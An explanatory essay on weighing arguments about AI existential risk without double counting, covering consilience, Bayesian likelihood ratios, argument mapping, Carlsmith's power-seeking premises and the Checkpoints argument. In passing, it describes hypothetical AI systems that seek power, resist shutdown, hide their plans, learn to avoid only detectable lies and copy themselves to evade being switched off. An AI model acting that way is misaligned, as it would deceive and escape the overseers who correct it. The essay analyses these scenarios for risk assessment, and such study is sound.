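# Comparing the Cases for AI Risk Optimism and Concern Without Counting the Same Evidence Twice

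## What it means for evidence to be independent

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether advanced systems could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. The optimistic case consists of the arguments that such a catastrophe is unlikely, and the case for concern consists of the arguments that it is likely enough to matter greatly.

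Many people in the debate have published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, ranging from almost 0 to almost 1. *We made a map of the doom debate*, Herrington's write-up of a 2026 project to chart the disagreement, reports that the computer scientist Yann LeCun puts the chance of extinction below 0.01%, while Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, puts it above 99.99%. Herrington gives no time limit for either figure, though in 2024 Yampolskiy spoke of 99.9% within a century. People also disagree about which threat is worst and how soon it might arrive. Differences of definition may explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

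Suppose an optimist about AI risk and someone worried about it each list five reasons for their view. The optimist says that today's AI systems mostly do what users ask, that developers fix faults as they find them, that companies lose money when their products misbehave, that governments will step in after early accidents, and that AI abilities grow gradually. The worried person says that a system with almost any goal would have a reason to gather resources, a reason to avoid being switched off, and a reason to hide its plans, that nobody can reliably read a system's goals from its inner workings, and that competition pushes companies to release systems too early.

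Having five reasons on each side doesn't show that the two cases are equally strong, because several of the reasons depend on the same claim. The optimist's points about developers, companies and governments all help only if dangerous faults are found while they are still small enough to repair. The worried person's points about resources, switching off and hiding all assume the system has long-range goals of its own. If either claim is false, that side loses three reasons. The length of a list also depends on how finely its writer divides the material, since anyone can split one reason into two.

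A premise is a claim that an argument needs in order to support its conclusion. A line of evidence is an argument together with the observations it relies on, counted as one item. Each list should be judged by how many of its lines of evidence could fail separately.

### Consilience

William Whewell (1794–1866) distinguished two kinds of success for a theory in *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences, Founded upon Their History*. A theory may predict new facts of the kind it was built to explain, or it may explain facts of a quite different kind, which its author did not have in mind. Whewell thought both were good, but the second far better. He called it the consilience of inductions, a "jumping together" of conclusions from unrelated classes of facts.

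Gravitation was one of his examples. Astronomers inferred a universal force from the small disturbances that the sun and planets cause in one another's motions and in the moon's. The same force then explained the precession of the equinoxes, a slow turning of the Earth's axis that had seemed unrelated. In another example, from optics, Thomas Young calculated the length of a light wave from the fringes at the edges of shadows, and the result closely matched his earlier calculation from the colours of thin plates.

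Whewell contrasted these with the theory that light consists of particles. Its defenders had to give the particles a new property for each new class of facts, such as "fits" to explain the colours of thin plates, "sides" to explain polarisation, and special forces for crystals. They could usually make the theory match the facts, but the match proved little, because agreement counts for much more when a theory has not been adjusted to produce it.

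Whewell knew of no case in which consilience had favoured a hypothesis that later proved false, and he concluded that it made a theory certain. Snyder (2022), in *Confirmation for a Modest Realism*, calls the claim of certainty clearly wrong but defends consilience as a useful test. Einstein's theory has since replaced Newton's theory of gravitation, which was Whewell's leading example. *Whewell's Consilience of Inductions* (2022) starts from the fact that later writers use the word in a considerably different sense from his. In a debate like the one about AI, it is more useful to use the word loosely, to mean the agreement of several independent lines of evidence on one conclusion.

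### Thirteen ways to count molecules

The best-known success of this kind is the French physicist Jean Perrin's argument for atoms. At the start of the twentieth century, scientists still disputed whether atoms and molecules existed, since nobody could observe one. Perrin set out to count them. If molecules are real, one mole of a substance (about two grams of hydrogen gas, for instance) contains a definite number of them, called Avogadro's number, and different ways of calculating it should agree.

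Perrin's own main method used Brownian motion, the jittering of microscopic grains in a liquid. He reasoned that the grains should thin out with height, as air does, at a rate that depends on a grain's weight and its average energy of motion. He measured the weight and counted grains at different heights to calculate the energy, which the kinetic theory of gases links to the number of molecules in a mole. By October 1908, three series of experiments covering 13,000 grains had given him a value of 7.05 × 10²³ for that number.

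Radium offered a completely different route. Radium atoms break up and shoot out helium atoms, which Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger counted by making each one jolt an electrical instrument. They found that a gram of radium emits about 34 billion helium atoms a second. Bertram Boltwood and Rutherford measured the volume of helium that a gram produces in a year, about 39 cubic millimetres. Dividing the number of atoms emitted in a year by this volume, and scaling up to a mole, gives 6.2 × 10²³. Max Planck had reached 6.1 × 10²³ from the theory of the radiation that hot bodies give off. In *Les Atomes* (1913) Perrin listed thirteen determinations, and according to *Viscosity from Newton to Modern Non-equilibrium Statistical Mechanics* they all fell between 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³.

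Coko's *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* examines why this persuaded people. Each determination depended on assumptions that a sceptic could doubt. Perrin had to assume, for instance, that Stokes' law, a formula for the drag on a ball moving through a liquid, still holds for grains that small. A mistake there would have made his figure wrong without affecting the count of helium atoms. For all the figures to be wrong and still agree, unrelated mistakes would have had to push them towards the same wrong number, when almost any number was possible beforehand. Most of the researchers had also worked at the same time without knowing one another's results, so they could not have adjusted their answers to match. Coko compares them to witnesses who have not been coached or bribed and have not based their stories on each other's. He calls the reasoning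 a no-coincidence argument and finds it in nineteenth-century writers besides Whewell, such as the astronomer John Herschel.

Philosophers still argue about what the thirteen determinations achieved. Robert Hudson, whose view Coko reports and rejects, thinks that Perrin had one trustworthy method, the height experiment, and used it to check the accuracy of the others. If so, counting thirteen determinations overstates the support. Hudson's view has some merit even if one does not fully accept it. Three of the thirteen came from Perrin's own work on Brownian grains, and all three needed the size of the grains, so an error in measuring it could have affected all three. The results also did not all agree at first. In 1908 Victor Henri filmed Brownian grains and concluded that Einstein's formula for their movement did not apply to them, and Perrin did further experiments to remove the doubt.

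Perrin's methods each produced a number, so they were unlikely to agree by chance. Most arguments about AI risk end in "likely" or "unlikely", and with only two possible answers, chance agreement is much easier. Five people tossing coins will all get the same result one time in sixteen. The reasons on anybody's list also agree because the writer chose them to support the same conclusion. Agreement within a list is therefore very weak evidence, and one has to look at how strongly each item bears on the conclusion.

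### Likelihood ratios and odds

The usual measure of that strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Whewell described an observation with a large ratio when he wrote that a correct prediction is "nothing strange, if the theory be true, but quite unaccountable, if it be not" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell*). The discovery of Neptune in 1846 fits his description, because Newton's theory had led astronomers to expect a planet.

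A ratio of 1 means that the observation is equally probable either way, so it is not evidence for either side. For example, today's chatbots are mostly polite. If a system with bad aims would be just as polite while people are watching it, its politeness has a ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence that its aims are good. An optimist may answer that bad aims would probably have shown up somewhere in many millions of conversations, which would put the ratio well above 1. The two sides agree that chatbots are polite but disagree about the ratio.

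Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief, turns a ratio into a change of opinion. Its handiest form uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Write H for the hypothesis and E for the observation, and read the upright bar as "given":

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The left side is the odds after the observation. The right side is the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. (The formula comes from dividing the ordinary version of the rule, P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), by the same rule for not-H, which cancels P(E).) If someone starts out undecided, with odds of 1:1, an observation with a likelihood ratio of 3 changes the odds to 3:1, or a probability of 75%.

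The same arithmetic shows roughly how far apart the two extremes of the AI debate are. A probability of 0.01% is odds of 1:9,999, and 99.99% is odds of 9,999:1. Moving from one to the other takes a combined ratio of almost 100 million, or about seventeen independent observations with a ratio of 3 each. People that far apart probably began with very different odds, or at least one of them has counted the same consideration many times.

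### Independence given the hypothesis

That calculation depends heavily on the observations being independent. Five independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 243, which takes an undecided person to 99.6%. If the five are versions of one observation, that person should only reach 75%.

Two lines of evidence are independent when, once we know whether the conclusion is true, learning one tells us nothing about the other. In symbols:

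P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

The same must hold with not-H in place of H. Substituting both equations into Bayes' rule shows that the likelihood ratio for the pair is the product of the two separate ratios, which is why we can multiply them.

The condition "once we know whether the conclusion is true" is easy to overlook. Two honest witnesses to a car crash are not independent in the everyday sense, since anyone who hears the first will expect the second to tell much the same story. But their stories match because they both saw the crash, which is why their agreement is informative. A connection is a problem when it would remain whatever the facts were, as when two people agree beforehand to tell the same story whether or not there was a crash.

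Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, build this condition into a small model. Each source has a probability p of reporting a claim if it is true and a lower probability q of reporting it if it is false, and its report depends on nothing except the fact it reports on. They assume for simplicity that all the sources are equally reliable. If n sources all report the same claim, and the claim had probability a beforehand, its probability afterwards is

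a / (a + (1 − a)xⁿ), where x = q/p.

Their x is the inverse of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 3 becomes x = 1/3. With a prior of a = 0.5, one source gives 75% and five give 99.6%, as before. Extra sources raise the probability only by increasing the exponent n, and a source that merely repeats another does not increase n.

Two arguments can be dependent even if they have different wording and different authors. Ten newspapers that print the same agency report are one source. In the worried person's list, the arguments about gathering resources and about being switched off both assume that the system has long-range goals, though they look separate and may well have been published by different people. Even if we knew for certain whether a catastrophe will happen, learning that one of these arguments holds up would still make us more confident in the other, because it would make those goals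 more probable. The definition therefore counts them as dependent.

One author can also supply two lines of evidence that are largely independent. Young calculated the wavelength of light from two different phenomena, although he already knew the first answer when he worked out the second. Most of Perrin's determinations avoided that weakness. Arguments can depend on each other because they share data or an authority, not only because they share a premise. The dependence is usually partial, so five arguments may provide more support than one but much less than five independent ones.

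### The order of work

A comparison that avoids counting the same evidence twice has to begin with writing out each case in full, including the premises its supporters normally leave unstated, since an overlap is hard to see when nobody has written down the claim that causes it. The next step is to draw each case as an argument map, a diagram showing which premises support or attack which claims and which premises work only together. With both maps side by side, one can look for the cruxes, the claims that would change someone's conclusion if they changed their mind about them.

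The next step is to test for dependence within each case. The simplest version is the premise-removal test, in which one supposes that a premise is false and sees which arguments still carry weight. Counting has to come after this test and include a discount for any overlap it finds. Counting earlier risks double counting, which means giving the same evidence or premise weight more than once because it appears in several arguments.

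The last step is to compare the optimistic case with the case for concern. The comparison is fair only if both cases have gone through the same earlier steps under the same rules, because people tend to spot overlapping evidence much faster in an opponent's list than in their own.

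## Writing out both cases as argument maps

An argument map starts with the conclusion that one side asserts and the other denies. The conclusion has to specify an outcome, a date, and the assumptions behind it. Many disputes about AI go wrong here, before anyone has offered a reason. Suppose an optimist says that AI won't drive humans extinct by 2100, and a worried person says that humans may someday permanently lose control to AI systems. Both could be right, for instance if AI systems took over in 2150 and kept a few million people in comfort.

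Published work has the same problem. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs three arguments that critics make in the media, and takes existential risk to mean the risk of human extinction. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2022) argues for concern and defines an existential catastrophe more widely, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. Swoboda and colleagues write that Carlsmith offers no definition, but he gives this one near the end of his report, following the philosopher Toby Ord. If people survived as powerless dependants of AI systems, Carlsmith would almost certainly call it an existential catastrophe, but it would not be one under the extinction definition.

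Estimates also depend on the end date and the assumptions. Carlsmith's original estimate was a chance of about 5% by 2070, which allows for a 35% chance that nobody can build the relevant systems by then. For someone who assumes the systems will be possible, Carlsmith's other opinions give about 8%. Disagreement can also shrink over a longer period. The Forecasting Research Institute found that sceptical and worried forecasters disagreed much less about bad outcomes over the next thousand years than about those this century.

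In the two examples below, the disputed claim is that by 2070, AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended will cause an existential catastrophe in the wide sense. Deliberate misuse of AI, for example to make biological weapons, falls outside this claim and needs its own map. An optimist has to argue that the claim is improbable.

### Premises, reasons and objections

An argument map places the claims that support a conclusion below it, with arrows pointing up. For example, the conclusion might be "Somebody will repair dangerous faults in AI systems in time", supported by two reasons from the optimist's list in the previous section, the one about companies and the one about governments.

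The premise that faulty products cost companies money supports the conclusion only if companies also try to avoid losses. Premises that work only together share one arrow, and if either is false, that arrow gives no support. The claim that governments force companies to make repairs after accidents has its own arrow because it would still give some support if companies did nothing by themselves. Drawing linked premises as separate reasons makes a case look better supported than it is, and the opposite mistake makes it look more fragile.

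A critic can object to a premise, for example by pointing out that some faults hurt strangers and cost the seller nothing. She can also accept every premise and object to the inference, the step from the premises to the conclusion. She might point out that a company can want to fix a fault and not know how. On the map, an objection to the inference points at the arrow instead of at a premise.

Most arguments also have unstated premises, which mappers usually draw in dashed boxes. A good way to find them is to imagine that the stated premises are true and the conclusion is false, and to ask what went wrong. In this example, perhaps nobody knew how to repair the fault, or nobody noticed it until too late. Adding only the premise about noticing gives this map:

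Conclusion: somebody will repair dangerous faults in AI systems in time.

- Arrow from companies: faulty products cost companies money + companies try to avoid losses + *people notice the faults early* (unstated)
- Arrow from governments: governments act after accidents + they can force companies to make repairs + *people notice the faults early* (unstated)

The overlap between the two reasons is now visible because the same words appear in both lines. When two arguments depend on the same claim, the mapper should always word it the same way in both.

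Some studies have tested whether practice with argument maps improves reasoning. In *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning* (van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming, 2004), university students practised with mapping software for twelve weeks. They gained roughly 0.8 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread) on a critical thinking test, but the study had no randomly assigned comparison group. *Improving Analytical Reasoning and Argument Understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) compared students in a twelve-week seminar on mapping philosophy texts with students who did not take it. The seminar students improved more on logical-reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, by 0.71 of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). Markers who did not know which group an essay came from also rated the seminar students' essays 0.87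 of a standard deviation higher than those from a parallel lecture course.

These are large gains for one term, although the maps may explain only part of them. Cullen and colleagues did not assign students to the seminar at random, and those who took it also received individual feedback every week. Some of the law school questions require students to identify the unstated assumption in a single argument, which is close to the skill a mapper needs. That skill may well carry over to spotting a premise that two separate arguments share, but neither study tested this.

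### Carlsmith's argument for concern

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and made it public in April 2021. It is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or hacking), make plans and carry them out, and understand fairly accurately what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith calls a system misaligned, roughly, if it would seek power in unintended ways because of problems with its objectives.

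His argument has six premises. The short names in the table come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a critique of the argument. Each estimate is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Estimate | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: people can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | AI progress may be slower |
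| Incentives: people have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of specialised tools may do the same work |
| Alignment Difficulty: it is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Training against visible power-seeking may go a long way, and tests may expose many problems |
| Power-Seeking: some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | People may act on earlier warnings |
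| Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may still contain it |
| Catastrophe: this loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems may create a good future |

All six premises share a single arrow, because the argument needs every one of them. Since each estimate takes the earlier premises as given, they can be multiplied:

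0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith put little trust in the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also called the result a lower bound, because a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, somebody might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

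In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note gives no new figures for the individual premises, so it's hard to tell which ones he had changed his mind about. In November 2025, when he was about to join the AI company Anthropic, his *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* put a "double-digit" probability on AI destroying humanity's entire future. This estimate has no deadline, so it can't simply replace the earlier one, which runs only to 2070.

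Each premise needs its own support, which could be shown in a smaller map beneath it. According to Thorstad, the leading arguments for Alignment Difficulty and for Power-Seeking both rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for achieving almost any goal. Supporters defend Power-Seeking by arguing that power would help systems with many different goals, and Alignment Difficulty by arguing that it is hard to think of useful goals for which power would not help. The same claim therefore appears beneath both premises on the map.

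Thorstad objects to the inference. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. Similarly, power might be useful to a system that would not disempower humanity to get it. The argument needs the much stronger claim that many systems would seek power to that extent. If he is right that leading arguments don't establish this claim, two of the six premises become less certain at once.

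A shared premise makes a chain of linked premises stronger than it would seem if you treated them as independent, and a list of separate reasons weaker. Suppose instrumental convergence has a 50% chance of being true, and Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking each have a 90% chance of being true if it is, a 10% chance if it isn't, and no other connection. Each then has a 50% chance overall. If a conclusion needs both, multiplying 50% by 50% gives a 25% chance that both are true, but the real chance is 41% because they tend to be true together. If they are instead separate reasons for the conclusion, the chance that at least one is true is 59%, compared with 75% if they were independent.

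Carlsmith's estimates allow for this in principle, since each one takes the earlier premises as given. But he admits it is hard to imagine fully accepting the earlier premises, and people who don't will underestimate how connected the premises are.

### The Checkpoints argument for optimism

The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the idea of an all-powerful, malevolent computer is "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI wiping them out and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was worried about AI himself, mainly because of misuse. The AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than humans at almost everything, would still need people for energy and computer chips, so it would have reason to keep them alive until machines could run the whole economy.

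Swoboda and colleagues combine these ideas into what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include the decision to build it, giving up control of the resources it needs, full automation of the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and the chance to shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

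The conclusion is that humans are able to prevent existential threats from superintelligence by making the right decisions at these points.

That conclusion is about what people *can* do, so it is compatible with a high chance of catastrophe. People could have prevented most of the wars that happened, for example. To show that a catastrophe by 2070 is improbable, the optimist also needs the premise that people will probably use at least one of the opportunities in time. That premise belongs on the map in a dashed box.

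Swoboda and colleagues find two more unstated premises behind the decision not to build a superintelligence. People must recognise that they are about to build something dangerous, and they must cooperate to stop anyone from building it. The paper gives reasons to doubt both. New AI models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and the tools for studying a model's inner workings can produce plausible but misleading explanations. Competition also gives companies a reason to play down risks. When the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI laboratory joined.

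The paper argues that the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists are even weaker. Such a system could earn money on financial markets, hack into military networks, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off.

Defenders of the argument have some good replies. The criticism of the later checkpoints assumes a system that is superb at everything, but less capable systems will probably come first, and people could apply the same checkpoints to them. Carlsmith, who is on the worried side, also warns that "better than human" does not mean "arbitrarily capable", and he expects much better defences by then, including other AI systems. On recognition, he quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argues that if progress is gradual, people should notice a serious problem well before it becomes catastrophic and have time to work on solutions.

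The failed pause of 2023 is also fairly weak evidence about cooperation. The letter asked companies to stop because of dangers that most of them did not think were close, and they might behave differently after a frightening accident. As precedents, Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents contributed to large cuts in nuclear power in countries like the United States, and that humanity has so far avoided cloning people. These replies help the optimist, but they add another premise to the map, that AI abilities will grow slowly enough to leave time between the first warnings and the real danger.

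At each of the five checkpoints, people have to recognise the danger before they can act on it, so the checkpoints are not five independent chances to avoid disaster. If they were independent and each had a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 97%. But if there is only a 50% chance that people recognise the danger at all, the total can't be higher than 50%, however many checkpoints there are. The real checkpoints are somewhat less dependent than this, since somebody who misses the danger at one may see it at the next, but we still can't judge how safe people are from the number of checkpoints alone.

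### Where the two maps meet

Both maps include the claim that people will notice and correct dangerous failures in time. The Checkpoints argument depends on this claim. Two of Carlsmith's premises require it to be false: Disempowerment requires correction to fail even after more than $1 trillion of damage, and Power-Seeking requires, in part, that people fail to act on earlier warnings. If both maps are on one page, the claim should appear once, with one arrow supporting the optimist's conclusion and another attacking those two premises.

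Drawing each consideration only once on the map helps prevent double counting. Carlsmith's 5% estimate already includes a 60% chance that people contain the problem even if all the earlier premises come true. An optimist who accepts the 5% and then halves it because people would notice the problem is counting that chance twice. A worried person who raises the estimate because competition between companies will make failures hard to correct is also double counting, since Carlsmith considered this too.

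The shared claim also strongly affects the total. If Disempowerment falls from 40% to 10% and the other estimates stay the same, the total drops to 1.3%. If it rises to 80%, the total is about 10%. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that his own numbers gave a total of about 3%, or nearer 4% after a second look. He said he differed from Carlsmith mainly because he was more optimistic about possible remedies, though he called the difference tiny compared with the uncertainty.

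Carlsmith gives three reasons early warnings may not be enough. More capable systems will be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, so there may be fewer warnings as the danger grows. Some companies may carry on despite warnings, as countries have done with climate change. And people may see a problem but not be able to solve it. If developers penalise a system for lying, for example, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect.

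Hidden warnings and reckless companies are objections to recognition and cooperation, the unstated premises that Swoboda and colleagues identified. The point about solving the problem adds a premise missing from their list, that the repair has to work, so mapping the case for concern has revealed a gap in the map of the optimistic case. "People notice and correct failures in time" is three claims: people notice the failure, they find a repair that works, and everyone whose systems could cause a catastrophe uses it.

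### How finely to split an argument

That claim could have been left whole, and no rule of logic determines when to stop splitting. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides Carlsmith's argument differently. For example, it lists as a separate claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training, whereas Carlsmith includes a related kind of awareness in his definition of the systems.

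The number of steps a claim is split into can change the estimate. Suppose an optimist thinks there is an 80% chance that people will correct failures in time. If asked separately about noticing a failure, repairing it and adopting the repair, she might say 80% for each, which multiplies to only 51%. Her estimate has dropped to about even odds, although she has learned nothing new. People are often reluctant to give any single step a very high probability, so extra steps tend to lower the total. This is one reason many people distrust long chains of multiplied estimates. Too few steps can also mislead, because a single broad claim hides how many things have to go right.

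Carlsmith tried to check for this by rewriting his argument with three premises. He kept Possibility at 65%, gave Alignment Difficulty 35%, and gave a disempowerment amounting to catastrophe 20%, which multiply to about 4.6%. He lowered Alignment Difficulty from 40% because he no longer assumed strong incentives, and without them fewer misaligned systems would look attractive to use. He also restated the argument in terms of things going well and got about 95%. The results agree, but he had spent a long time thinking in terms of six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent, so he did not expect the exercise to remove much bias.

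It also matters which side presents its case as a chain. In Carlsmith's version, a catastrophe requires six things to happen, which makes it look unlikely. In *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk*, Eli Lifland objects that this framing may push readers towards estimates that are too low. He would rather ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which such a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Reaching that state also requires many things to go right, so writing those as a chain would make safety look unlikely.

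Both sides should therefore be split by the same rule. A sensible rule is to divide a premise only when a reasonable person could accept one part and reject the other. Somebody could easily believe that people will notice dangerous failures but won't find a repair, so the rule allows that division in both maps. If the map of the Checkpoints argument needs separate premises for noticing, repairing and adopting, the map of Carlsmith's Disempowerment has to include the same three steps as the ways in which correction could fail. The two maps need not have the same number of premises. As a check, one can merge the smaller premises in both maps and compare the cases again. If a different side now looks stronger, the first result came from the splitting.

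## Existing maps and models of the AI risk debate

Several people have tried to put all or much of the AI risk debate into a single diagram. The main attempts are a 2019 diagram of hypotheses, a larger software model that grew out of it, a thesis that uses language models to automate that kind of modeling, and a 2026 tree of scenarios. All four use boxes joined by lines, but the lines mean something different in each, which largely determines whether a reader can see that two arguments depend on the same premise.

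### Cottier and Shah's diagram

Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019) diagrams hypotheses they considered important and controversial. Alignment here means getting an AI system to reliably do what its overseers intend.

Many of the boxes in Cottier and Shah's diagram hold yes-or-no questions. One asks whether the first artificial general intelligence, or AGI (a system that matches people at almost every economically useful mental task), will behave like a single agent pursuing its goals without limit. Other boxes hold research approaches or possible outcomes, such as many powerful AI systems existing at once. Arrows marked Yes, No or Defer lead from a question to whatever that answer makes more plausible. Defer is for people who think the question is still too vague to answer. An arrow represents a flow of evidence or a loose connection, and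 Cottier and Shah warn readers not to treat it as a logical implication.

The diagram can show one premise supporting several arguments, because several arrows can leave the same box. For example, if the first AGI is a single agent of this kind, a disastrous failure would probably be harder to recognise in advance, a superintelligence would be more likely to resist correction, and there would be more reason to want something close to mathematical proof that a system is safe.

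The diagram includes an approach, correcting course through feedback, that closely resembles the previous section's claim that people will notice and correct failures in time. A sudden jump in AI ability, or failures that nobody can recognise, would leave less time for this. One reader suggested adding the question of whether AI researchers will be careful by default, since feedback only helps if somebody acts on it. One of the pair agreed that this was a crux.

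Cottier and Shah's diagram has no numbers, so it can show that a premise matters in several places but not how much. It also omits premises they thought uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, such as that people will use AI where mistakes could be catastrophic. This is a serious gap when comparing the two sides, because a premise that everyone concerned about AI risk accepts probably supports many of their arguments, and an optimist may well reject it.

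Missing arrows are also hard to interpret. One reader found no arrow from the hypothesis that current machine learning methods will scale up to AGI to the outcome of many powerful AI systems, though the connection seems obvious. Someone who had asked earlier about a different arrow was told that the connection wasn't strong enough for the diagram's "clutter budget". So a missing arrow could mean that two claims are unrelated, or only that their connection was left out to limit clutter. The first reader began rebuilding the diagram in software that calculates with probabilities, then stopped to ask whether a newer version existed. By then, in October 2021, a larger team was publishing one.

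### The MTAIR project

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) set out to extend Cottier and Shah's diagram and turn it into a model with probabilities. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led it, and Cottier was on the team. The project published its model first in a series of posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, which Manheim (2021) introduced, and then in a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022).

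Each node (a box in the diagram) holds a hypothesis or a quantity. A module is a box that contains a smaller diagram. The modules cover arguments from analogy, the routes to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), what happens after it arrives, the effects of safety research, and the ways things could go wrong. HLMI means machines that can do almost all the economically relevant information-processing work that people do.

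An arrow between two nodes means that learning about the first should change one's estimate of the second, even if the first doesn't cause the second. For example, one arrow leads from the arrival date of HLMI to the number of scientific breakthroughs still needed to build it. If HLMI is only a few years away, there are probably few breakthroughs left to make.

The model also has "alias" nodes, which are copies that link back to an original node. The team used them where a hypothesis in one module affects another. Readers can see the hypothesis everywhere it matters, but the software stores it only once, so a change to the original changes every copy. Copying a box on paper would invite double counting because the copies would not be linked in this way.

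### One module that feeds two debates

The module on analogies and general priors about intelligence shows how this works. It collects evidence from human evolution, machine learning, human culture, the history of AI and the human brain, along with broad philosophical views about what intelligence is. People use this evidence to argue about how hard it will be to improve an AI system that is already at about the human level. For instance, the human genome is small, which may mean that the brain's design is fairly simple and that better designs are not hard to find. The module produces estimates for four questions:

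- Are improvements in intelligence difficult at about the human level?
- Do they quickly become much harder beyond it?
- Is there an upper limit not far above the human level?
- Do further improvements depend mainly on the intelligence already available, or on slow outside processes such as physical experiments?

The answers affect the debates on timelines (when HLMI will arrive) and takeoff (how AI develops from there to superintelligence). Sammy Martin and Daniel Eth explain the link to takeoff in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021). If improvements are difficult, HLMI probably needs many separate breakthroughs, and the last one is unlikely to cause a sudden jump. The difficulty also affects how much AI systems gain from extra hardware, and so whether one project can pull far ahead of the others. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research until progress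 is extremely fast, depends on the other three answers, at least if better software drives it.

An example with invented numbers shows why the connection matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that improvements near the human level are easy, and that timelines and takeoff have no other connection. If improvements are easy, HLMI has a 70% chance of arriving soon and a 60% chance of leading to a fast takeoff. If they are hard, the chances are 20% and 10%. The overall chance that HLMI arrives soon is then 45%. If someone becomes convinced that takeoff will be fast, the chance that improvements are easy rises to 86%, and the chance that HLMI arrives soon rises to 63%, even though a fast takeoff can't cause an early arrival.

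Someone who treated timelines and takeoff as separate debates would leave the estimate at 45%. They might also list "HLMI will arrive soon" and "takeoff will be fast" as two independent reasons to worry, even though both come partly from the same belief about how hard intelligence is to improve.

Differences in one underlying belief may explain why people read the same evidence differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who is extremely worried about AI, treats human evolution as an example of a huge gain in ability under fairly constant pressure for intelligence. Paul Christiano, who expects smoother progress, does not. The MTAIR team proposed that the two men's disagreements about evolution and about AI takeoff both come from an unstated belief about how difficult improvements are.

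Alias nodes keep a hypothesis in the model from being counted twice, but they don't stop overlapping evidence for it from being counted twice. The team estimated the difficulty of improvements with a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies likelihood ratios as if all the evidence met the independence condition from the first section. But some of the evidence overlaps. The machine learning evidence includes systems such as GPT-3, an early large language model that acquired many skills through scaling. The evidence from the history of AI is that general methods using more computing power tend to beat hand-designed ones, and recent machine learning is one of the main examples. Because the classifier multiplies the likelihood ratios for both, it counts the overlap twice.

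The classifier does have one advantage. It separates whether a claim about, say, the brain is true from how much that claim tells us about AI. People are often much surer of the first than the second.

Some shared premises have no node in the model. In the notes to their post, Martin and Eth write that the model treats intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as roughly one quantity, an assumption that the AI risk analyst Holden Karnofsky has argued is probably false. For example, a language model's accuracy on a test might rise only from 99% to 99.9% while its economic value grew enormously. The estimates of sudden jumps, intelligence explosions and economic growth all use this assumption, but because it has no node, nobody can change it and see how those estimates change.

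### What became of the numerical model

The team planned to ask experts for probabilities and feed them into the model. The software would then sample repeatedly from the experts' distributions to estimate the chance of each outcome. Manheim's *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the last post in the series, explains that this had to wait because experts disagreed about what many of the terms meant, so they might have been answering different questions.

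The team therefore began with pile sorting, a method from sociology and anthropology in which participants group cards with AI safety terms in whatever way seems useful and explain their groupings aloud. When Manheim wrote the post, the team had tried its methods internally but not with outside experts, and the next steps depended on feedback. The 2022 report describes an "initial software-based implementation" that can take probability estimates, which is well short of the original plan.

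Manheim planned to include "meta-uncertainties", such as the unreliability of all long-term forecasting and the possibility that the model itself had the wrong structure. Including them would be useful in any model of this debate, because such errors could affect every estimate at once.

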